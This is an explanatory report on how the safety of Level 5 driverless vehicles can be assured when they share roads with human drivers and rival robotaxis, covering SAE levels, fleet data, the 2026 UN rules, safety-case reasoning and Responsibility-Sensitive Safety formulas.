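# Safety and assurance when Level 5 driverless vehicles share roads with human drivers

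## What Level 5 means and who shares the road now

In a driverless vehicle, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving and no human inside is ready to take over. The ADS includes both the hardware, such as cameras and radar, and the software that steers and brakes. Several companies now run driverless taxis in American cities in mixed traffic, meaning on streets shared with human-driven cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. This is hard when one company's cars drive among human drivers, and the task changes and gets harder when several companies' cars use the same street. It is harder still for Level 5, by which engineers roughly mean a car that can drive anywhere a competent person could.

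The level numbers come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE International is an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. The standard's six levels divide the work of driving between the human and the system.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
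| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or brakes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving and copes with its own failures, within set conditions | Nothing, and need not be there |
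| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, without set conditions | Nothing, and need not be there |

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD). They are the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances the developer designed the system for. An ODD can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

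Suppose a robotaxi's ODD is the mapped part of one city, in dry weather and rain. A passenger cannot book a ride to a farm beyond the edge of the map, and when it snows the operator may take the cars out of service. Level 4 allows both refusals. A Level 5 car must drive in both cases if a typically skilled human reasonably could. It may still pull over for a white-out, a flooded road or glare ice, because a human driver could not manage those either. SAE International defines Level 5 within a region of the world, so a car that could drive every road in the United States but stopped at the Canadian border for legal reasons would still qualify.

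A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively verify a level, and a car designed for Level 5 is still Level 5 if it meets one road it cannot drive. A company could therefore correctly label a car Level 5 while having shown very little about its safety. The level does determine how much the company would have to show. For Level 5, it would have to show that the car is safe in every situation a competent driver might meet, and nobody can list all of those situations.

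SAE International last revised J3016 on 30 April 2021, and that text is still current. A new edition is on the way, since the standards bodies have marked the international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. Work on the successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call J3016 the prevalent taxonomy today and collect many complaints about it. It was written for specialists, but journalists and car buyers use it too, and they read the levels as a ranking of merit, which SAE International expressly rejects. Kim and colleagues add that even experts may disagree about where Level 4 ends and Level 5 begins.

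### The working terms of assurance

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that its car stops in time for people who cross outside the crosswalk at night, on certain streets and up to a certain speed. It would then have to support that claim with track tests, simulations and road miles. For a Level 4 car, the stated use is normally the ODD, which limits the conditions the argument must cover. A Level 5 safety case would have almost no such limits.

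A safety management system covers the company rather than the car. Its audited procedures for finding and controlling risk over the product's life specify who hears about a near miss, who can order cars off the road, and who checks that a repair worked. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest American fleet, recalled 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some of them drove into closed construction zones on freeways. It then stopped all freeway rides while it changed the software, and later brought them back gradually, as The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* recounts. In effect, the company shrank its ODD until it had a fix. A Level 5 developer could not do that and still offer Level 5, so it would lose one of the most useful safety measures of the present fleets.

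When an ADS cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. UN texts call this a mitigated risk condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to do this without human help. The car may stop on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, but SAE International also accepts a stop in the car's current lane. Stopping in the lane may well be the least risky option for the car and its passengers, but it may delay or endanger the traffic behind.

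Remote assistance is advice from a distant human to an ADS that keeps driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a robotaxi stops because an object ahead seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the ADS to proceed. If the distant human steered or braked, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. The definitions allow remote assistance at Level 5 as well as Level 4, so a Level 5 fleet could still depend on distant staff and the radio link to them.

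### The fleets in late 2026

No Level 5 vehicle is on the road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives Level 4 as the highest level in deployment.

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its service covered 15 metropolitan areas by October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened only in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Weekly rides exceeded 500,000 that month (MATR, 2026, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*).

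The number of these vehicles in each city is less certain because Waymo does not publish it. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reports Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge* gives more than 700 for Phoenix, so the city figures are accurate to within a few hundred at best.

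Waymo's cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues use. By October 2026, the company was adding 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo also expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within one week of October, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

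The other fleets have driven far fewer miles. Tesla had reached one million unsupervised miles when its two-seat Cybercab went into service, some 200 million behind Waymo, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in the summer of 2026 and started supervised tests in Houston and San Diego. Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule requires operators to report mileage, and that companies other than Waymo publish little or none. Nobody can compute a crash rate without mileage, so the American evidence on safety is mostly about Waymo.

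Every driverless mile so far has also been inside an ODD that the operator picked, and Waymo's driverless miles included no freeways up to the end of 2024. This record can support confidence in a Level 4 service on the roads where it runs, but it covers only some of the roads and conditions that a Level 5 vehicle must handle. Those are probably the easier ones, since a company has good reason to open first where its system drives well.

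### Austin, with several makes on one street

Austin is the clearest example of different makes sharing the road. A make here means the developer whose ADS drives the vehicle, regardless of who built the body. Axios (2026) reports that in April 2026 Waymo, Tesla and Zoox were operating on the city's streets, while Avride and Volkswagen's ADMT were testing there. The City of Austin also lists Hyundai's Motional, which was still mapping. Waymo had 300 vehicles in the city and had covered 10.7 million driverless miles.

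These vehicles differ in ways that affect the people who encounter them. A Zoox has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter cannot climb in and move it, and in April the city's fire department was still waiting to learn how its crews could take one over. Some of Tesla's robotaxis look much like driverless cars from the next lane but have carried a safety monitor, who sometimes takes the wheel when the car fails to merge.

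Texas has kept a public register of automated vehicles since a new state law required companies to enroll. The Serbian article *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026) reported that in June the register listed 577 Waymos, 317 Avrides and 42 Tesla robotaxis. By late November it listed 1,107 Tesla Cybercabs alone, including 285 added in a single day, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Riders had logged only 518 of them. Some registered cars may not be in service, and riders will have missed some that are, so the working fleet could be anywhere between the two figures. Either figure is far above the 42 robotaxis Tesla had registered about five months earlier.

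### Three kinds of problem

The oldest problem is how a driverless car interacts with humans. Much of human driving relies on cues that people read without effort but an ADS may miss. A fire captain told Axios that first responders in Austin have repeatedly reported vehicles that failed to recognize hand signals or the stop arm of a school bus. In San Francisco, a city transport official told Planning Magazine, police officers directing traffic have had to place a motorcycle in front of each robotaxi to hold it still. Waymo responds that its software has made great progress with hand signals over the years. That may be true, and a company can keep working on this kind of problem on its own because it can study human drivers and police officers.

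Two human drivers who reach a narrow gap together sort it out with a wave or by creeping forward. Two ADSs from rival companies may be badly matched, even if each is cautious and passes its own developer's tests. A developer can run its software against itself in simulation, but it does not normally have a competitor's software to test against. The mildest bad outcome is a deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for another and none can move. Austin has already had a standoff of driverless cars.

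There may be nobody responsible for the traffic as a whole. During a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars froze at intersections because they could not respond to blinking red lights. One car that stops when its software can't handle a situation is a small problem, but many cars with the same software can stop at the same moment and block a district. Empty driving also adds up across a fleet. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger. No single trip breaks a rule, and a safety case for one vehicle would have no reason to mention the total empty miles.

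Texas law can leave gaps in responsibility for driverless vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles authorizes Level 4 and Level 5 operations and can suspend them, while cities may not regulate driverless vehicles. The City of Austin can collect reports of incidents, which it does not validate, and pass them to the operator concerned. It had documented 296 by mid-2026. An official at the National Association of City Transportation Officials told Planning Magazine that cities have "few — if any — tools" to align the companies' operations with their own goals.

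All three problems would remain at Level 5, and the last might get worse. Today a company operates every robotaxi, so a city at least knows whom to call. One example in ISO/SAE's text is a Level 5 car whose owner sends it empty to the airport to pick up the family. If many households did that, each vehicle on a street could have a different owner dispatching it.

There are four main views on how to assure safety in mixed traffic. The first is that each developer should show that its own ADS is safe, whatever else is on the road. The second is that all vehicles need common rules of safe driving, precise enough for a machine to follow and an outsider to check. The third is that vehicles of different makes must coordinate, because good conduct by each vehicle will not be enough. The fourth and most skeptical is that nobody can assure the safety of unrestricted driving before it begins.

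## The view that each driverless system should be shown to be safe on its own

A developer can change its own software but can't control how anyone else drives. People who favor assuring one ADS at a time therefore treat other road users as part of the environment, along with rain and potholes.

There are strong practical reasons to assess each system on its own. A regulator who wants a fault corrected needs someone who can correct it, and when Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones, only Waymo could change their software. If two rivals share a duty, each can blame the other. Companies that keep their software secret also don't have to cooperate with each other, and a newcomer can enter a city without a competitor's consent. States already license human drivers this way. An examiner tests one learner in whatever traffic is on the road that day, without checking how that learner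 would interact with other new drivers.

Supporters can add that a car able to cope with drunk drivers, drivers who are lost and teenagers on scooters should also cope with another company's robotaxi, which will probably be more predictable than any of them. If so, a second or third make of driverless car on the street adds little to a problem the developer had to solve anyway. How far this holds depends on what the developer assumes about other people's driving in its safety case.

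### A safety case for one left turn

Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left at a traffic light. Its light is green, but oncoming traffic also has a green light and has priority. The numbers below are illustrative.

The developer first claims that, at intersections with traffic lights and a 30 mph limit inside the mapped area, the ADS turns left without causing a collision or holding up traffic unreasonably. The developer then identifies the hazards. The car may pull out into too short a gap. A van waiting to turn the other way may hide a motorcycle. The car may have to stop across the oncoming lane because a pedestrian steps into the side street when the turn is half finished, or a fault may stop it there. The car may also wait so long that drivers behind swerve around it.

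For the short gap, the car must travel about 16 meters before its rear bumper clears the oncoming lane. If it accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², that takes √(2 × 16 / 2) = 4 seconds. The developer adds a 2-second margin, so the ADS goes only when the nearest oncoming car is at least 6 seconds away. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), that is 80 meters.

The 80 meters are enough only if the oncoming driver keeps to the speed the sensors measured. A driver who sees the light turn yellow and accelerates at 2 m/s² will cover 70 of those meters in 4 seconds and arrive half a second after the robotaxi has cleared the lane. To keep the full margin against such a driver, the ADS would need 116 meters, or 8.7 seconds at the measured speed.

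That extra caution means a longer wait to turn. If 1,200 cars an hour come the other way at random intervals, the share of gaps longer than *t* seconds is e^(−t/3). About one gap in seven is longer than 6 seconds, but only one in 18 is longer than 8.7. The developer has to decide how badly it expects other people to drive, and the decision affects both the risk of the turn and the length of the queue behind the car.

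Each assumption then needs evidence before release and a check afterward.

| Assumption about others | Possible evidence | What the developer monitors after release |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming drivers rarely accelerate harder than 2 m/s² toward a turning car | Recordings of approaches to the same intersections | Turns that ended with less than a second to spare |
| Oncoming drivers brake if the turn takes longer than expected | Recorded near misses; simulated drivers that react | How hard oncoming cars braked |
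| Pedestrians sometimes cross against the signal | Track tests with dummies; simulation | Stops inside the intersection |
| When two vehicles hesitate, one of them moves within a few seconds | Recorded standoffs with human drivers | Waits in which neither vehicle moved |

Safety engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram and attach its assumptions as "context". *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, an experimental system that drives in a simulator and accepts instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and one of its assumptions is that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. But real drivers react to the car in front of them, as would another ADS. Tests against random traffic therefore leave out the part of the left turn that depends on two parties responding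 to each other.

Supporting the claim with road miles alone would be slow. To show with 95% confidence that the system has fewer than one collision per million left turns, the developer would need about three million turns without a collision, all with the same software. This is because, if the true collision rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no collisions in *n* turns is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The oncoming traffic would also have to stay the same. If a rival's ADS is driving a fifth of that traffic a year later, the three million turns are evidence about a different mix of drivers from the one now on the road.

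Developers fill the gap with track tests and simulation, and after release they can watch for near misses. The European Commission tested some warning measures on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In the Commission's paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN working documents on vehicles, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. So near misses are informative, but the drivers were human, and distance to the vehicle ahead applies to following a car, not to turning across its path.

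The safety case also has to change with the car. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that developers can no longer make a case by collecting the documents that standards require, and proposes that they build the argument alongside the system and revise both together. In the left-turn example, a software update that made the car accelerate faster would change the 4-second figure and everything calculated from it.

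### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted two sets of rules that take this approach (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical basis but is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether and how to use it. Both sets of rules cover systems from Level 3 upward that do all the driving within a defined operational design domain, or ODD (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A Level 5 vehicle would seem to qualify, although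 its manufacturer would have difficulty defining an ODD for a system meant to drive wherever a human could.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to take effect about a month after the June vote. Regulation No. 26 changes nothing in a country until that country acts on it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

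Under the draft on which the American government invited comments in January 2026, an ADS must be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Neither that draft nor the guidance proposed since defines that level numerically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that nobody can yet measure it, and noted that NHTSA, the American road safety agency, had written that the necessary data, methods and metrics do not exist. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants stricter rules than the Alliance does, made much the same objection.

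A proposal from July 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to show that an automated driving system (ADS) is safe, but they would have to explain their method. One option is to compare the ADS with a reference driver. For a left turn, the developer could simulate an attentive human with a fixed reaction time in the same traffic and show that the ADS avoids every crash the simulated driver avoids. Another option is to list what good drivers do, such as never making an oncoming car brake hard, and show that the ADS does the same. The proposal treats no approach as better than the others, so two manufacturers could win approval for left turns with quite different ideas of how a careful driver turns through a gap in traffic.

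The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must show that its simulations are credible. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). This is sensible because a driverless vehicle will meet far more situations than a test track can reproduce, but it means that much depends on who reviews the safety case. Consumer Reports fears that American companies would attest to their own safety unless somebody independent reviews the case. The Alliance answers that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to review a safety case in the depth the draft envisaged. If the Alliance is right, approval will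 rest heavily on the manufacturer's own judgment for some years.

After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes the draft as requiring prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance objects to the thresholds. It says "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a modern car can need a tow after a minor knock to a sensor.

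### What the rules require toward others

The draft required manufacturers to describe other road users and the traffic context as part of the ODD, and required the ADS to detect and respond to anything relevant to its driving. An annex listed the behavior of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026, Sentient Futures asked the experts to include animals in the definition of "other road users" too, and some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

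The draft's most disputed duty was that the driving behavior of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable, given hidden objects, unpredictable people and the physics of braking. However, the word "cause" already excludes crashes that others bring about. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a February 2026 proposal to amend the clause, so the adopted wording may differ. A separate proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop treating every collision as an example of a failed requirement, since some are unavoidable and others are not caused by the ADS.

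This fits well with assuring one system at a time. If an oncoming driver runs a red light at 60 mph and hits the car during the left turn, that driver caused the crash, and the developer need only show that its car did what a careful driver could have done. When two ADSs collide because each misjudged the other by a second, it is less clear which system caused the crash.

Sidley's and Consumer Reports' descriptions of the draft mention no duty to test an ADS against another manufacturer's. The approving authority apparently treats a rival's robotaxi like any other road user. The experts have left related matters for a second phase, including connectivity between vehicles and signals to people outside the car. The group begins that work in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029. The GlobalAutoRegs agenda includes interactions with other road users. *First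 UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, reasonably describes the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Unreasonable disruption of traffic

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation No. 185 requires an automated driving system (ADS) to avoid unreasonably disrupting the flow of traffic. This requirement is meant to prevent developers from achieving a low collision rate through unlimited waiting, as with a car that avoids left-turn collisions by never turning left.

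But ordinary driving disrupts other people all the time. A car that joins a freeway makes somebody ease off, and a car that waits to turn left holds up everyone behind it. On 28 April 2026, Britain proposed a change to the draft guidance on the paragraph, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The proposal replaces "prevent normal interaction" with "allow normal interaction", and "require other road users" with "may technically require". It is meant to make clear that an ADS may use on-ramps, slow for traffic lights and wait at unprotected turns, even though others have to adjust their speed.

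Britain's reading is surely right, since a car that could never make anyone slow down could hardly leave a parking space. But if other road users may have to adapt, the developer may count on their adapting in the safety case, and the second row of the table above becomes a legitimate assumption. "Unreasonable" also remains a judgment. The summary of the British proposal gives no limit on how long a car may wait at a left turn, and the right limit might well differ between a quiet suburb and a bus route.

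The guidance as a whole is still a draft, and the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In September, British officials listed requirements for which the regulation contains no specific method of assessment. The experts have also postponed deciding what follows when a car reaches its minimal risk condition in a place that contributes to a later collision. This question matters most to the road users around a robotaxi that stops halfway through a left turn.

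### Other people's behavior in the standards

Manufacturers also work from technical standards, which differ in how they account for other road users. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses harm that occurs when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm was not good enough for the situation. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, including those not yet known. They treat another driver's behavior as a condition that may expose a weakness in their own system. A typical example is a motorcycle coming fast from behind a van. They consider a rival's ADS only to the extent that it does something their system handles badly.

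UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, is organized around the safety case. It contains long lists of things the developer must consider or give a reason for leaving out, with a chapter on interaction with humans and other road users, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires the developer to define safety performance indicators, which show whether the assumptions in the argument still hold once the cars are on the road. This is its most useful requirement for mixed traffic. If the left-turn case assumes that oncoming drivers brake when they need to, the developer must monitor whether they do. A new make of driverless car that brakes later than people do would then show up in the data, provided the developer had thought to define that indicator.

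ISO/TS 5083 covers safe design, testing and monitoring after release. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives its scope as Levels 3 and 4, so a Level 5 developer could use the method but could not claim that the document covers its product. The specification also exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published, which include many of today's fleets.

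Waymo outlined its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The paper's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it divides hazards into those of the vehicle's architecture, its driving behavior and the service in operation. In some tests, Waymo compares the ADS's response to a danger created by someone else with that of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Few real drivers are that attentive, so the comparison is demanding. However, the other party is normally a human driver who has made a mistake. Good results therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars handle human error well, but they are little evidence of how the cars would handle errors by a competitor's software.

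Regulators can set some of the assumptions. The EU's existing law on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use. If rules specify how an oncoming driver behaves, every developer at least has to design left turns around the same assumptions about human traffic. Formal distance rules go further by specifying both what a vehicle may do and what its developer may assume about other traffic.

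### Two safe systems that do not fit together

Critics object that two systems can each satisfy a safety case and still act incompatibly. Developer A's safety case supports the claim that if everyone else behaves in the ways the case allows for, A's vehicle will stay within a defined set of behaviors and be acceptably safe. Developer B's case has the same form. For the two vehicles to be safe together, every behavior that each may produce must be one that the other's safety case allows for. Neither case includes that check, because neither developer knows which behaviors the other's vehicle may produce.

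Two driverless vehicles could get stuck at a left turn even if each had been shown to be safe on its own. Vehicle A inches forward to signal a turn, as a human driver would, and waits for the oncoming car to pass or clearly stop. Vehicle B, coming the other way, slows to a crawl whenever a car inches toward its lane, and waits for that car to turn or hold still. Because B has neither passed nor clearly stopped, A holds still. B then starts up again, A inches forward again, and B slows. Nobody has crashed, and both safety cases are intact. Both developers assumed that when two vehicles hesitate, one of them moves within a few seconds. They had good evidence for this, but it all came from encounters with human drivers.

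The objection is stronger for such standoffs than for collisions. One vehicle's guarantee never to hit anyone can depend on the other's making the same guarantee, because at each moment each vehicle relies only on what the other has done so far. A guarantee to get moving cannot always depend on the other vehicle's guarantee in this way. If A is guaranteed to go only once B has gone, and B only once A has gone, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

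Defenders of single-system assurance can reasonably reply that the developer should widen E_A to cover any behavior that physics and ordinary traffic allow, whoever or whatever is driving. The developer should also give its car a way out of a standoff that depends on nobody else. If each ADS waited for a random time and then either committed to the turn or gave it up, two cars would very rarely keep making the same choice, and their developers would not have to share any code. The disruption clause already gives each manufacturer a reason to do this, since a car that sits in an intersection risks breaching its own approval, whatever the other car did. Draft guidance also made failure to meet the driving requirements reportable, so a manufacturer that judged a standoff unreasonable would apparently have to tell the authority.

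This answers much of the objection, but two weaknesses remain. First, wider assumptions lead to longer waits, as when usable gaps fell from one in seven to one in 18, so a developer cannot simply assume the worst of everyone. Second, someone has to notice a mismatch before any safety case can account for it. The approving authority is best placed to notice, because it may hold both companies' files. The Alliance, however, wants assessors to judge each system against the regulation alone, uninfluenced by what they learned from a competitor's. It has a legitimate reason, since a safety case contains years of proprietary work. But under that rule, the only body able to compare E_A with G_B before release could not use the comparison, and the companies would discover a mismatch only after their vehicles were on the road.

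A Level 4 operator can partly account for other companies' driverless cars because it chooses the cities it operates in. A developer entering Austin, for example, could study how Waymo's, Tesla's and Zoox's cars behave at left turns there and include the findings in its safety case. A Level 5 developer would have to allow for every make of driverless car in an entire region, including those that reach the market after its own approval.

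## The view that all vehicles need common rules of safe driving

If all cars obeyed the same driving rules, a developer would only need to know those rules and would not have to study every competitor's car. The rules would also apply to makes that reach the market later. They would have to be much more exact than a traffic code. A code can require drivers to keep a safe distance, but software needs that distance in meters, and an inspector needs a way to check that the car kept it.

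The clearest proposal of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the risk of a fatal crash at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and thought the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that through road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles, so they wanted a safety property that a developer could prove instead.

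The property RSS requires is that the car never cause a crash, as in the UN draft, and also that it make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. RSS does not require the car to avoid all crashes, since a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if a neighboring car swerves into it. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law. A careful driver prepares for what other people might reasonably do, rather than everything they could physically do, and RSS defines "reasonably" numerically.

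### The following distance

The first rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may still be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes at no less than a set rate until it stops. The smallest safe gap between the two bumpers is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

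| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 3 m/s² |
| b | Least braking of the rear car once it has responded | 4 m/s² |
| B | Greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the half second before it brakes, the rear car covers 10.4 meters and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. From that speed it needs another 57.8 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters, so the gap has to be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 meters.

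Under RSS, a gap shorter than d is dangerous, and both cars must then make a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B. A rear car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way cannot hit a front car that keeps to its limit, because every dangerous situation ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this for car-following in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines.

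The original derivation assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a robotaxi that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a heavy truck that brakes at only 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the robotaxi's final stopping point is well behind the truck's. But the truck starts to brake first, and a robotaxi right behind it would hit it while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula gives a gap of about 2.4 meters. Any human driver would leave more than that, so the error is easy to repair, but the original formula contained it despite having a proof.

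### Cutting in, right of way and hidden road users

The second rule forbids reckless cutting in. RSS defines a safe sideways distance the same way as the following distance. If each car drifts toward the other for the response time and then stops drifting, a small margin must remain between them. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the duty to respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was already behind the other in the same lane and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake. If the cars were side by side and one moved over, that car must stop moving over.

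The third rule is that drivers give right of way and do not take it. A car on the road with priority may drive normally, and a car on the other road must be able to stop before it enters the intersection. But a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is room to do so. A car without priority may also go if the other car can still stop in time, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider crucial in dense traffic.

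It makes a large difference to the left turn described earlier, in which the developer's robotaxi waited until the nearest oncoming car was 80 meters away. Suppose the oncoming driver takes a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². That driver needs about 44 meters to stop from 30 mph, so RSS would allow the robotaxi to turn with a little over half the original distance. The robotaxi would wait less, but the safety of the turn would depend on the oncoming driver braking.

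The fourth rule covers hidden road users. A car pulling out beside a building must assume that the building may hide an approaching car. It could never pull out if it had to allow for any speed, so RSS sets a limit on how fast a hidden road user might reasonably be moving, which depends on the place and on who has priority. Similar limits apply to pedestrians. With a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², someone standing on a residential street could move half a meter before stopping again, so a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them.

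A fifth rule requires a driver to prevent a crash that someone else is about to cause, as long as doing so does not cause another one.

These duties determine blame, because a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. When two cars in plain view of each other collide, at least one must have broken a rule, and recorded speeds and positions should show which. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions happen if everyone obeys the rules, a result they call "utopia". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively.

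### Two makes with different numbers

The gap in the example depends heavily on the braking values. The table assumes cars 5 meters long, all at 20 m/s.

| Rear car's least braking b | Front car's greatest braking B | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |

A developer thus has a strong reason to choose a high *b*, and may do so honestly if its cars have good brakes and dry roads. But *B* describes the car in front, which another developer may have built. Suppose one developer's car follows at 43 meters, on the assumption that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the car ahead comes from a rival that set the limit at 10 m/s². If the rival's car brakes at that limit, the follower needs a gap of 48 meters and in the worst case will hit it at about 14 mph. Each developer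 can show that its car obeyed the formula with the numbers it had chosen. Developers whose cars share a road therefore need to agree on at least the value of *B*, and to use it both as an assumption about the car in front and as a limit on their own cars' braking. Koopman and colleagues point out, however, that a car that may not brake at full strength will hit some things it could have missed.

Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, show that testing each make against the same reference car is not enough to avoid this problem. In their model, cars follow one another at the same speed and spacing but differ in how quickly they react and how hard they brake.

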